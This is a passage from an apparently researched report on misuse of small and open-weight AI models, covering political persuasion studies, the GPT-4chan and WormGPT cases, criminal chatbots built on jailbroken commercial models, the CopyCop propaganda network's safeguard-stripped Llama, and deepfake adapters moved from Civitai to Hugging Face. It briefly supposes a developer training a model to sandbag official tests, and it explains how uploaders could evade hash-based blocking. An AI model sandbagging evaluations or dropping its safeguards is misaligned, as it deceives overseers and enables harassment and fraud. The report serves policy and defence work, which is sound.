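Conversations are more persuasive than single messages, and model size seems to matter somewhat more in conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with 19 models. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points of persuasion. But the researchers also raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

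The open models became more persuasive when they wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and a second model chose the most persuasive one. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, Hackenburg describes this as fine-tuning very small models to match massive proprietary ones, but fine-tuning the open models on the most successful conversations produced no significant gain. The second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations, so the full system was not small, and it depended on a company that could have cut off its access. To avoid that dependence, a propagandist would need to build a small scoring model and collect the conversations to train it, and the experiment didn't test whether that would work as well.

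Small models' weaker factual knowledge could also make them less persuasive in conversation. Of the eight strategies Hackenburg and colleagues tried, telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. But a propagandist doesn't need the facts to be true, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent experiment, from November 2025 with 6,157 people, but the experiment doesn't settle the matter because it tested only frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

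The evidence on phishing is less direct. Puri cites an experiment with Claude 3.5, a large closed model, and points out that several open models under 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. This makes it plausible that small models could write good phishing emails, but people might prefer a model's answers for reasons unrelated to its ability to deceive.

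A campaign requires more than a capable model. The phishing simulation assumes that the attacker already has access to the company's email accounts, which may be the hardest part. The botnet simulation counts posts but not the work of creating thousands of accounts and keeping them from being deleted. The original Ubiquiti fraud and Brexit campaign took place before modern chatbots, so a language model would mostly help by saving labour.

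Sexual deepfakes fit the simulation much better. Their makers don't have to deceive anyone or break into anything, and a single image can do serious harm. Cheap computing power and a free image model are most of what an offender needs.

### Four proposed remedies

Since lowering compute limits would catch too much, Puri considers four alternatives and their weaknesses. One is for regulators to test models directly for dangerous abilities, such as deception or persuasion, and then review or restrict the worst ones. But good tests take expertise to write and soon go out of date, and a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on the official test while keeping its harmful abilities. Puri concludes that this approach would need a skilled, well-funded regulator. Current practice is far from that. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and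 colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all four of its proposed standards for evaluation.

Defenders could also use AI, for example to recognise cloned voices or repair software before criminals attack it. This resembles the long contest between spam and spam filters. Puri worries that attackers have the advantage in some fields, because designing and releasing a pathogen may be much easier than making a vaccine and getting it to a whole population. Many firms also can't afford good defences.

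Filters can block harmful output, and watermarks, which are hidden signals in generated text, images or sound, can warn people that a machine made it. Puri notes that a phone fraud script may look much like ordinary telemarketing, so a filter for offensive content would miss it. Puri also notes that people can often get around filters with simple prompts. On a home computer, the user can switch off a watermarking program as easily as a filter.

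The last proposal is to make society more resilient through media literacy, better reporting of AI incidents and tighter control of the materials and data that attackers need. Someone with an AI-designed virus still needs a laboratory to make it. These measures don't depend on the model's size or on finding every copy, so they suit small models better than the other three proposals do. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND report, similarly concludes that export controls can give governments more time, but that in the long run governments will have to control whatever people need to cause harm with a model. Puri cautions that building resilience takes money and cooperation across many sectors, and that finding the right points to protect is very difficult.

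## Chatbots built for abuse, crime and propaganda

People have already used small language models for real campaigns, unlike Puri's hypothetical ones. In 2022, a YouTuber used one to fill a forum with hateful posts. In 2023, a programmer sold criminals a chatbot that supposedly ran on the same base model, and by 2025 a Russian propaganda network was probably running a small model on its own servers. Sellers often advertise criminal chatbots as new models built for crime, but investigators who managed to examine them mostly found ordinary commercial models, and some buyers received nothing.

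### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about GPT-4chan in June 2022. Kilcher had built the model by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, on three and a half years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where many users express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. Bots running GPT-4chan then posed as people on the same board. According to The Gradient (2022), they made more than 30,000 posts in a few days, about half of them within 24 hours. Users soon concluded from the volume that a bot was responsible.

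Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where anyone could download it or try it in a browser. The company had no content policy for such a case, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, first decided to keep the model online with warnings but without the browser version. He called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but thought the model could help researchers study toxic text and the weaknesses of existing tests. According to Fortune (2022), he wrote that the company would probably have discouraged the experiment if Kilcher had asked.

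After researchers objected, Hugging Face hurriedly added a feature that restricted downloads, then blocked them altogether. By then, people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and some had posted copies elsewhere. In *Conditions for availability*, a discussion thread on the site, a staff member explained that the company couldn't find a licence or access system that would limit the model to research. They also acknowledged that Kilcher had contacted the company a few weeks before the release, and that staff should have asked him to delay it.

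Many critics accepted that someone might have a good reason to train such a model. In the thread *Decision to Post*, Hugging Face user KCramer could understand the training but not why Kilcher let the model make 30,000 unfiltered posts. In the same thread, the doctor and safety researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner objected to the unrestricted downloads and wanted Hugging Face to copy medical databases, which require researchers to register, describe their project and sign an agreement. Hundreds of AI researchers later signed a statement condemning the deployment.

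Kilcher asked critics to name a concrete harm that people couldn't already cause with GPT-J or an older model, which was a reasonable question about uplift. The Gradient answered that a finished model saves a harasser the work of training one, and GPT-4chan had taken about three months to develop. But Kilcher withheld the code for the posting bots, so a harasser would still have had to write that.

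Kilcher's other defence was that GPT-4chan scored slightly better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The Gradient pointed out that all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so a model could raise its score by forgetting some misconceptions and answering more randomly. A later remake, frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, also casts doubt on the result. Its developers trained a newer 7-billion-parameter model on more than 2 million threads from the same board, and the model's TruthfulQA score fell by almost 8 points.

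The remake also shows that a repository achieves little by blocking one file, because the forum posts and suitable base models are public and anyone with modest skills can repeat the training. Yotsuba's developers offer the weights only to researchers they have vetted, but this restriction is voluntary.

### WormGPT

In mid-2023, a seller on Hack Forums, an English-language site with a busy market in cybercrime tools, began advertising WormGPT as an alternative to ChatGPT for illegal work. Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023) reprints the report by the security firm SlashNext that made the model famous. SlashNext's researchers asked WormGPT for an email pressing an employee to pay a fraudulent invoice. They found the result "remarkably persuasive", although they didn't test it on anyone. They described WormGPT as a version of GPT-J that the seller had allegedly trained on data about malware.

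WormGPT may have had the same base model as GPT-4chan, GPT-J, but the evidence is thin. WormGPT's maker, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told Krebs on Security (2023) that the service had used GPT-J since its launch, but wouldn't discuss where its models came from. The programmer said WormGPT was no different from other uncensored models, or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak (text that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse), except that it had a bigger dataset.

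By August 2023, WormGPT's programmer claimed to have blocked requests about ransomware, financial crime, murder and several other subjects, and wanted people to see the service as "uncensored" rather than criminal. But the programmer was still telling forum users that it could write malware that antivirus programs wouldn't detect.

The programmer claimed about 200 paying customers, with licences costing €500 to €5,000. Two hundred licences at the lowest price would have brought in €100,000. In *Malla*, a study presented at the USENIX Security conference, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) found two cryptocurrency addresses that had received 84 payments worth $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The figures fit better if most customers paid the monthly price of €109 that Lin and colleagues recorded, and some customers may have used other addresses. But 57 of the 84 payments totalled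 only $1,542, or about $27 each, so there may have been few full-price sales.

Lin and colleagues also paid for WormGPT but never received access, and other buyers made the same complaint on criminal forums. One reviewer, quoted in ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?*, called it "just an old cheap version of ChatGPT" and said it was just as restrictive. SlashNext's test shows that a working product existed, but none of these accounts independently confirms which model it used. The seller eventually announced WormGPT's closure, blaming media attention.

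Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, traced two later products that other sellers offered as WormGPT on another criminal forum. One used Grok, a commercial model from Elon Musk's xAI, and the other used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The smaller version of Mixtral has about 47 billion parameters, which is above the usual cutoff for a small model, but at 4 bits per weight it just about fits on a good consumer graphics card.

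### What lay beneath the criminal chatbots

The study by Lin and colleagues is still valuable because it examined a whole market instead of one famous product. The researchers searched nine underground markets and forums for 145 terms related to language models and collected 13,353 listings posted between November 2022 and October 2023. They filtered the listings with GPT-4 and checked the results by hand. Only 25 listings, for 14 services, offered malicious chatbots. The researchers obtained nine of these services, buying seven and getting two as free samples.

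The researchers also searched Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where people can build a chatbot by adding instructions to an existing model. They found 198 more chatbots there that would produce malicious code, phishing emails or fake websites. This brought the total to 212, of which they could test 207.

To identify the underlying models, the researchers read source code where they had it, inspected network traffic and looked at hosting pages. For three services, they also trained a classifier to recognise a model from its answers. The table also includes the other cases for comparison.

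| Product | Model beneath | Evidence | Who could withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | Fine-tuned GPT-J | Published by its maker | Nobody, once copied |
| WormGPT (2023) | GPT-J | Maker's word | Nobody, if true |
| BadGPT, XXXGPT | GPT-3.5 | Traffic or hosting page | OpenAI |
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 | Traffic and classifier | OpenAI |
| Evil-GPT, WolfGPT | OpenAI's Davinci models | Source code | OpenAI |
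| DarkGPT | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | Seller's claim and classifier | OpenAI |
| FreedomGPT | Uncensored version of Llama 2 | Seller's documents and classifier | Nobody |
| CodeGPT, MakerGPT | None; they relied on jailbreaks | Samples | Provider of the buyer's chatbot |
| WormGPT variants (2025) | Grok; Mixtral | Simonovich's research | xAI; nobody |

Six of the nine services therefore ran on OpenAI's models, and only FreedomGPT used an open-weight one. Lin and colleagues emphasise the criminal use of "uncensored" models, but they count OpenAI's Davinci models as uncensored because those models would answer without filtering. That label can give the impression that more criminals ran their own models than the study found.

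The public chatbots look even less like home-made models. Of the 198, only two used Pygmalion-13B, an open-weight model, and the rest used models from OpenAI or Anthropic. This is partly because the researchers looked on Poe and FlowGPT, which exist to give people access to models that are already running.

None of the nine services was found to run on a model that its seller had evidently trained. It is unclear what the other five had. WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took the researchers' money and sent nothing, and the seller of DarkBERT became suspicious and refused to sell. One of these might have had a custom model that the seller showed only to trusted customers, but a seller with no product would have behaved in much the same way.

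Among the products that investigators could examine, sellers usually took an existing model, added instructions or a jailbreak, and charged for access, rather than building their own model. BadGPT was built for crime but ran on ordinary GPT-3.5, so a ban on harmful models would have missed it.

The balance may since have moved towards open-weight models. CyberScoop describes products called WormGPT as usually "cobbled together from open-source models and other toolsets". The best newer measurement is of supply. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) analysed 8,608 public repositories of open-weight models with modified safeguards. That isn't a count of criminal products, and one model may appear in several repositories. But with these models publicly available, a criminal with a decent graphics card has little need to build or buy one.

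### How well the products worked

Lin and colleagues gave each chatbot 31 requests drawn from the sellers' advertisements, three times each. When asked for malicious code, EscapeGPT and DarkGPT produced code that compiled (that is, code a computer could turn into a program) about two-thirds of the time, compared with 5 percent for XXXGPT. Every phishing email from WolfGPT was readable, and two-thirds also got past a spam filter. Price was a poor guide to quality. None of the emails from BadGPT, which cost $120 a month, passed the filter, compared with 27 percent of those from Evil-GPT, which cost $10.

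Code that compiles may still be useless to an attacker. Two security professionals examined 30 samples that had compiled and evaded antivirus scanners, and judged 26 of them malicious. The chatbots did much worse at writing code to attack specific targets. The researchers requested programs to exploit two known flaws in a piece of business software and got 50, of which only 22 compiled and none worked. More than a third of those 22 just printed a description of the flaw.

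The chatbots' phishing was also less convincing than what criminals were already writing. In a survey of 83 adults in the United States, participants recognised 78 percent of the chatbots' phishing emails, compared with 69 percent of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. The gap was wider for fake websites, at 73 and 58 percent. Participants also mistook more than a third of the genuine emails for phishing, so general suspicion explains some of their success. The survey left out sender addresses and web addresses, which people normally use to spot a fake.

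In 2023, these products gave experienced criminals little help, though they might have helped a beginner. The results are weak evidence about products sold today, because a resold commercial model improves whenever its provider releases a better version, and small open-weight models have also improved a great deal.

### Cutting off access

When a criminal chatbot runs on a commercial model, the model's provider can shut the chatbot down, sometimes unintentionally. OpenAI retired its Davinci models on 4 January 2024 as part of replacing old products, and WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT all stopped working as a result.

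Deliberate enforcement was less effective. A demonstration copy of XXXGPT stayed on Poe from July 2023 until at least March 2024, although it plainly broke the site's rules. Lin and colleagues reported the malicious chatbots to Poe and FlowGPT in autumn 2023. Poe asked for the chatbots' names, but FlowGPT never replied. In March 2024, 87 of the 125 on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still available.

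Simonovich told The Record that xAI could in theory recognise the instructions that turn Grok into WormGPT and cancel the seller's access, but called this a "cat-and-mouse game". A determined seller can reword the instructions and open a new account, though xAI still sees the requests and has another chance to detect the seller each time.

Mistral can't cut off a seller's access to Mixtral, because the seller can run a copy on any suitable machine. Authorities can still target the seller's business. Several of the sellers in Lin and colleagues' study used ordinary web hosts and cryptocurrency payment services, which could have stopped serving them. But the storefronts of WormGPT, XXXGPT and BLACKHATGPT were still online in June 2024.

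### CopyCop

The clearest case of a group moving to its own models is CopyCop, a propaganda network of fake news websites that the security company Recorded Future has followed since March 2024. The company's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) described how the network used AI to copy articles from real news outlets and give them a pro-Russian slant.

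In 2025, the network had set up more than 300 websites by September, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). The company thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. It cites Washington Post reporting and US Treasury statements that the GRU paid for Dougan's AI servers.

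Several clues suggest that CopyCop now runs its own models:

- At a Moscow event in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were biased against Russia and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama.
- A website with ties to Dougan had a login page for software that people use to chat with models on their own servers.
- In a French television interview, Dougan's screen showed a script calling Ollama, a program for running models locally.
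- One article on a CopyCop site still contained a message from the model, which gave January 2023 as the date its knowledge ended.

Together these make a good case for self-hosting, but the evidence for a particular model is weaker. Recorded Future named two stripped versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters as likely candidates, partly because they were the most popular and partly because Llama's knowledge cutoff was about right. But models often give the wrong cutoff date when asked, and the report refers to the base model as Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in another.

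Both candidate models are free downloads that other people had already altered. Dougan said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to fine-tune models on the government's point of view. Recorded Future's evidence doesn't show whether he did the fine-tuning, so CopyCop may have a purpose-built propaganda model or a general model with its safeguards removed and instructions to slant the news.

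Other methods contribute more to the network's reach. Of 35 websites aimed at Americans, 29 had only republished rewritten news. This filler makes a site look established, so the operators can later use it to publish a fabricated story, often with a deepfake or a fake whistleblower. Friendly influencers then spread the story on social media. The language model probably helped the network add sites in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

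Running a model stripped of its refusals has also caused CopyCop some trouble. Several articles went online with the model's requests for clarification still in them, apparently because it struggled to produce output in the format the operators wanted. Recorded Future suggests that removing the refusals may have made the model worse at following instructions. The advantage for the operators is that they have no account that an American company can close.

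### What investigators can see

The methods behind these findings all have gaps. Tracking underground markets shows what sellers advertise and charge, but not whether their products exist. It also misses private sales and, more importantly, anyone who downloads a free model and uses it at home. As models stripped of their safeguards get easier to find, a shrinking market could mean either that criminals have lost interest or that they no longer need to pay.

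Test purchases let investigators examine the product itself, but only if the seller delivers. Asking too many questions can end the sale, as it did with DarkBERT. Lin and colleagues needed approval from their university's ethics board, and asked for a free sample first to give criminals as little money as possible. Even when a purchase succeeds, investigators learn only which model the product used at the time, since a seller can switch models without telling customers.

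Investigators can find traces in a model's output without contacting the operator, which makes this method useful against a group like CopyCop. But operators leave these traces through carelessness, and one who proofreads will leave far fewer. Classifiers such as the one Lin and colleagues built can identify the model behind text that has no such traces, but theirs could choose only among six models. It reached a precision and recall of 0.87 on those six, and would presumably have attributed any other model's text to whichever of the six it most resembled.

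A seized server would give the best evidence. Police could compare the model file with published ones, find any adapter or training data, and perhaps recover records of what users requested. That could show, for example, whether Dougan fine-tuned a model. But investigators have to find the server first, and it has to be in a country whose police will help. Recorded Future traced several of Dougan's projects to an address in Russia.

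## Image models of real people on public repositories

Image models of real people were much easier to study than criminal chatbots, whose investigators had to buy the products or wait for an operator to make a mistake. Makers of the image models shared tens of thousands of them openly on Civitai, usually with the person's name in the title. Most were adapters for general image models such as Stable Diffusion. Civitai banned them in May 2025 under pressure from payment firms, and within two months thousands had reappeared on Hugging Face.

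### How many models there were

Civitai let uploaders tag a model "Celebrity". Hawkins and colleagues found in their Oxford study that models with this tag were almost always meant to generate photorealistic images of a real person. By December 2024, the site had 34,439 models with the tag, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times.

The researchers called all of these "deepfake models", whether or not anyone used them for sexual images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 percent of them "sexy" and well under 1 percent "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). The tags don't reliably show how the models were used, because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people and uploaders who admitted to making them risked removal. Some uploaders were open about it anyway, including one who wrote that the training pictures were "nsfw", so the results would lean that way too. Anyone could also run an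 innocent-looking portrait adapter at home with a pornographic base model, so nobody knows what share of the downloads led to sexual fakes.

Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names and excluded those that were rarely downloaded. They labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand, based on the models' names and descriptions.

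| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion models examined | 3,872 | 7,119 |
| Of these, models of real people | 11 (0.3%) | 799 (11%) |
| Flux models examined | 1,286 | 3,072 |
| Of these, models of real people | 186 (14.5%) | 1,085 (35%) |

About 96 percent of the models of real people in this sample depicted women. Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models, 97 were of women, though the researchers didn't check the gender of all 34,439. Not all the subjects were famous. One woman whose model carried both the "Celebrity" and "Instagram" tags had fewer than 10,000 followers.

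Hawkins and colleagues report that making an image model of a real person can take as few as 20 images, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. They took these figures from model descriptions, a guide on Civitai and a YouTube tutorial, and didn't train a model to check them. Some of the most popular models used around 200 images, but many people have that many photographs of themselves online.

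### Who made them and who asked for them

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, analysed data on 231,252 Civitai models, nearly all of them adapters. They counted 33,804 adapters with a "person of interest" flag, a total similar to the Oxford study's, which was based on a different label. After cleaning up the names and merging duplicates, they listed 16,078 people. Actors were the largest group, and among women the second largest was adult performers.

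A few uploaders made many of the models. Hawkins and colleagues counted 2,804 accounts that had posted a celebrity model. One account had posted 975, and about half had posted only one.

Users who couldn't make a model could pay someone who could. Civitai's "bounties" let them offer a virtual currency, worth a dollar per thousand units, for the best response to a request. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. They used GPT-4.1 to find requests involving real people and confirmed 323 by hand, of which 289 were for women and 31 for men. Biometric Update reports that 86 percent of the deepfake requests involved adapters, which suggests that most of these customers wanted a tool they could reuse.

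The true number was probably higher than 323. GPT-4.1 refused to process the sexual or violent example pictures attached to around 2,100 bounties, so the researchers gave it only the title and description for these. It could therefore have missed a request that showed a woman's photograph without naming her. Only 24 of the 323 requests counted as explicit, but the winning adapter for a non-explicit request could still be used to make explicit images.

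Consent was almost impossible to check. In four cases the requester claimed to be the person pictured or that person's spouse, and one made the claim only after other users questioned the ethics of the request. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* describes at least one bounty targeting a private person with no significant online presence.

Very little money changed hands. Bounties paid about $5 or $6 on average, although some requesters also discussed paying outside the system. Tips for all the celebrity models in the Oxford study came to about $1,500, or four cents per model. Most uploaders evidently had a motive other than money, which mattered once payment firms got involved.

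### Payment firms force a ban

Civitai first tried a narrower rule, prohibiting bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that the requests continued. The site also had a notice for bounties involving real people, which allowed only non-sexual images and explained how the person depicted could request removal. It appeared on 86 percent of the non-explicit deepfake requests but only 58 percent of the explicit ones.

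Payment firms had more success, pushing Civitai in spring 2025 to ban several kinds of pornography, including depictions of incest. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the site also stopped people from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find.

A few weeks later, on 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and images of real people. The company said it had to do this by a deadline that week to continue talks with "specialist payment partners". It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law on intimate images that President Trump had just signed. The laws may have influenced the decision, but the payment deadline explains why the company acted so quickly. Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted celebrity and pornographic models under similar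 pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

Payment firms were effective regulators partly because they didn't have to show that anyone had broken the law. Two months after the ban, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* pointed out that neither the United States nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing tools for making sexual deepfakes. A card company can set the same conditions for a site's customers in many countries at once, and a site that needs the income will act quickly. Civitai says in *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) that it once had a filter working within hours of a payment firm's new requirement.

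Payment firms are protecting their own business, and their demands may be poorly matched to the harm. Civitai's ban covered fully clothed pictures and even fan art of Indiana Jones, because Harrison Ford played him. People who wanted to mock a politician lost their models, as did people making sexual fakes. An ordinary user would probably also struggle to challenge a card company's decision.

In October 2025 Civitai launched a service that takes standard card payments through Stripe, which it says better moderation made possible. Sites that don't depend on payments for adult content have less reason to improve their moderation. Hugging Face, whose investors include Google, Amazon and Nvidia, was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026, and presumably almost none of it came from celebrity adapters.

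Developers of base models can also use their licences to put pressure on repositories. In July 2025, Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, banned the use of its models to generate sexually explicit content. Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would withdraw Stability's core models from its own image generator. The new terms couldn't stop people from running copies they already had.

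### The copies on Hugging Face

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to save their work before deleting it, and other users had already started an archive. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. The earlier counts make that figure plausible. If people had kept adding celebrity models at December's rate of nearly 2,400 a month, Civitai would have had about 46,000 by late May, and the ban also covered models of real people who weren't celebrities.

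Volunteers coordinated the archive in a Discord channel with hundreds of members. They used a program that moved models to Hugging Face in batches, and gave them names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would find nothing. To find a copy, people entered the deleted model's name or old address on a separate website, which showed sample images and a link to the copy. 404 Media used the same website to find more than 5,000 copies.

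The copies may not have broken Hugging Face's rules. Hawkins and colleagues had quoted a ban on content published without the consent of the people it represents. 404 Media read the policy in July 2025 and found a ban on sexual content made without consent, but no explicit ban on models of real people.

Transformer then found dozens of models on Hugging Face whose filenames showed they were for pornographic images of particular women. It also found one explicitly for sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. After the journalists sent a list of links, Hugging Face removed some models but left others up, and didn't ban the accounts responsible for much of the archive.

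In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that most of those accounts still existed, though some or all of their content was gone. The site also hosted adapters for making fake nudes of members of Congress and a senior American judge. One user had posted more than a dozen adapters of people in or around politics. These may have been new models or old ones from Civitai, so we can't tell from them how much of the archive survived. But their presence shows that after a year of press coverage, Hugging Face still wasn't finding such files reliably, even when the filenames made their purpose clear.

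### Checking names and tags

The easiest way for a repository to find these models is to search their names, tags and descriptions. This works well when uploaders want strangers to find their models, as they did on Civitai before the ban. It can also reveal the uploader's intent. The filenames of the politicians' adapters showed that they were for use with BigLust, a base model that people mainly use to make pornography, which is much stronger evidence of intent than a woman's name.

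A ban gives uploaders a reason to hide who their models depict. Even before May 2025, many had replaced letters in celebrities' names with similar-looking numbers or symbols, and Wagner and Cetinic had to reverse this before they could identify anyone. Searching for people's names can't find models with names like "Test model". Checking against a list of famous people also misses private individuals, such as somebody's former girlfriend, even when the model uses their name.

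Adapter files sometimes contain the captions used in training, and a repository could read these even when the model's title is neutral. Wagner and Cetinic found at least one sexual term in the captions of about half the popular Civitai models that still had them. But software writes most of these captions, and the most common captioning software learned its vocabulary from an anime website full of sexual tags, so it may apply those tags wrongly. An uploader can also delete the captions before posting the file.

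### Matching file hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Civitai identifies its models with one called SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same hash, even if it is renamed, and the chance of two different files sharing a hash is negligible.

A repository can keep a list of the hashes of models it has removed and block any new upload whose hash matches one. It can also check the files it already hosts, which would have been a good way to find the renamed copies on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could have asked for the spreadsheet of deleted models and their hashes that Wagner and Cetinic had given 404 Media. Users could also look up a model by its hash on the archivists' own website.

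Hash matching fails as soon as somebody changes the file, because SHA-256 repeatedly mixes the input so that every bit affects the whole hash. For example, the hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. The hashes of two nearly identical files are no more alike than those of two unrelated files, so a repository can't find near matches by comparing hashes.

An uploader could therefore change a file's hash by deleting the captions, storing the weights at lower precision or changing one weight by an amount too small to see in the pictures. Merging the adapter into a base model or training it again on the same photographs would also produce a new hash. People used the original hashes to find the archived files, so the archivists had a reason not to alter them. If Hugging Face had started blocking those hashes, the archivists could have used a short script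 to alter every file and record the new hashes.

Comparing the weights themselves would be harder to evade. An adapter with rounded or slightly altered weights is still numerically very close to the original, and a repository could look for that similarity. This check would probably miss an adapter retrained from scratch, because training starts from random numbers and can reach a similar result with quite different weights.

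Someone also has to decide what belongs on the list. Two of the copies on Hugging Face were models of Vladimir Putin, which people might well want for satire. A match with Civitai's deleted models proves only that Civitai removed the file, and Civitai's rule is much broader than Hugging Face's.

### Checking outputs

A repository could also run each new model and inspect the images it generates, but it would need the right base model and often the word that triggers the subject. With thousands of uploads a day, this would be expensive. The images would also show a woman's face without revealing who she is or whether she agreed to be depicted.

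A repository can check images more easily when people generate them on its own servers. Civitai began scanning generated images with an AI model in March 2025. Before that, it relied on text rules covering 18,000 concepts and combinations. It now also checks for celebrities and has users rate images for explicitness. Civitai's account of these changes doesn't include error rates, so it is hard to say how well they work. The changes don't affect models that people have downloaded.

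Hugging Face leaves most moderation to its users. Its "Spaces" are small web apps that people build on the site, including many that edit photographs. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task. They used a language model to search each app's source code for signs of moderation. Only 3 percent of the Spaces moderated their output, and none moderated users' input.

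The Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published a letter in which Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain this. Hassan cited press reports that the company considered it technically impossible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. A single filter might not work for every Space, because users write the code and their apps handle prompts and images in many different ways. But Hugging Face could require anyone who publishes an image editor to include a check. Free checks exist, and the few Spaces with moderation typically use one that comes with Stable Diffusion.

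*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Childhood, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content. In December, however, the Commission sent its first questions about the spread of nudification apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, an article on the Romanian news site Ziare.

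### Acting on reports

Hugging Face asks people to use its site or email to report models that break its rules. Reports can catch models that software misses, because a woman shown in a model's images can recognise her own face and knows whether she gave permission. But she first has to learn that the model exists, and she may never find out if it is called "LORA" and only an outside index connects it with her.

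Reports also tend to deal with one file at a time. Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of links in July 2025 and soon found many more models from the same users. A handful of people had posted much of the archive, so suspending an account after several clear violations would remove more models for the same effort. Those people could open new accounts, but a new account that uploads hundreds of adapters in batches is fairly easy to spot.

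### Whether the ban reduced harm

The ban removed the easiest way to get these models. In late 2024 Civitai had 12 to 13 million visitors a month, any of whom could search for an actress, look at some samples and download a model of her. After the ban, they had to know about the archive to find one. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that this would significantly hamper the makers of sexual fakes, "at least temporarily". The ban probably deterred people who would only have made a fake on impulse.

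404 Media found about one copy on Hugging Face for every ten models that Civitai had deleted, but the other nine may still be available elsewhere. The count covers one website at one moment, while volunteers were still uploading. Many people also had their own copies from the 14.9 million earlier downloads, and they have other places to share them. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes forums where people who spread sexual fakes trade tools and advice across several platforms, with the more technically skilled gathering on sites such as 4chan.

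At least some of the models clearly moved to Hugging Face. In December 2024, Hawkins and colleagues found only 197 models of real people in their sample from the site, compared with more than 5,000 the following July. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Oxford researchers looked only at fairly popular models with certain words in their names. But the archivists were openly trying to move models there from the other site, which largely explains the increase.

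None of this measures harm, which depends on how many fakes people make and share. The studies didn't compare that number before and after the ban, and Ghosh and colleagues leave the ban's effects to future research. That research could reasonably start with downloads. Celebrity models on Civitai had averaged more than half a million downloads a month. If the copies on Hugging Face attracted only a few thousand, that would be good evidence that the ban had reduced casual use, although download counts would miss files that people share privately.

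Image editors have made models of particular people less necessary, because the user needs only one photograph and doesn't have to train a model. Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face. They gave each an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and asked for the same picture topless, and seven produced it.

The researchers ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week to see what people wanted from these tools. They recorded 1,081 different requests and returned an error message each time. About 60 percent of the requests sought to undress or sexualise someone in the picture, and nearly all of those people were women. The researchers call their figures a lower bound because they hadn't advertised the Spaces as sexual, but that seems too confident. To protect privacy, they didn't record who sent each request, so a few persistent users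 could account for many of them. Some users may also have come because other sites had refused them.

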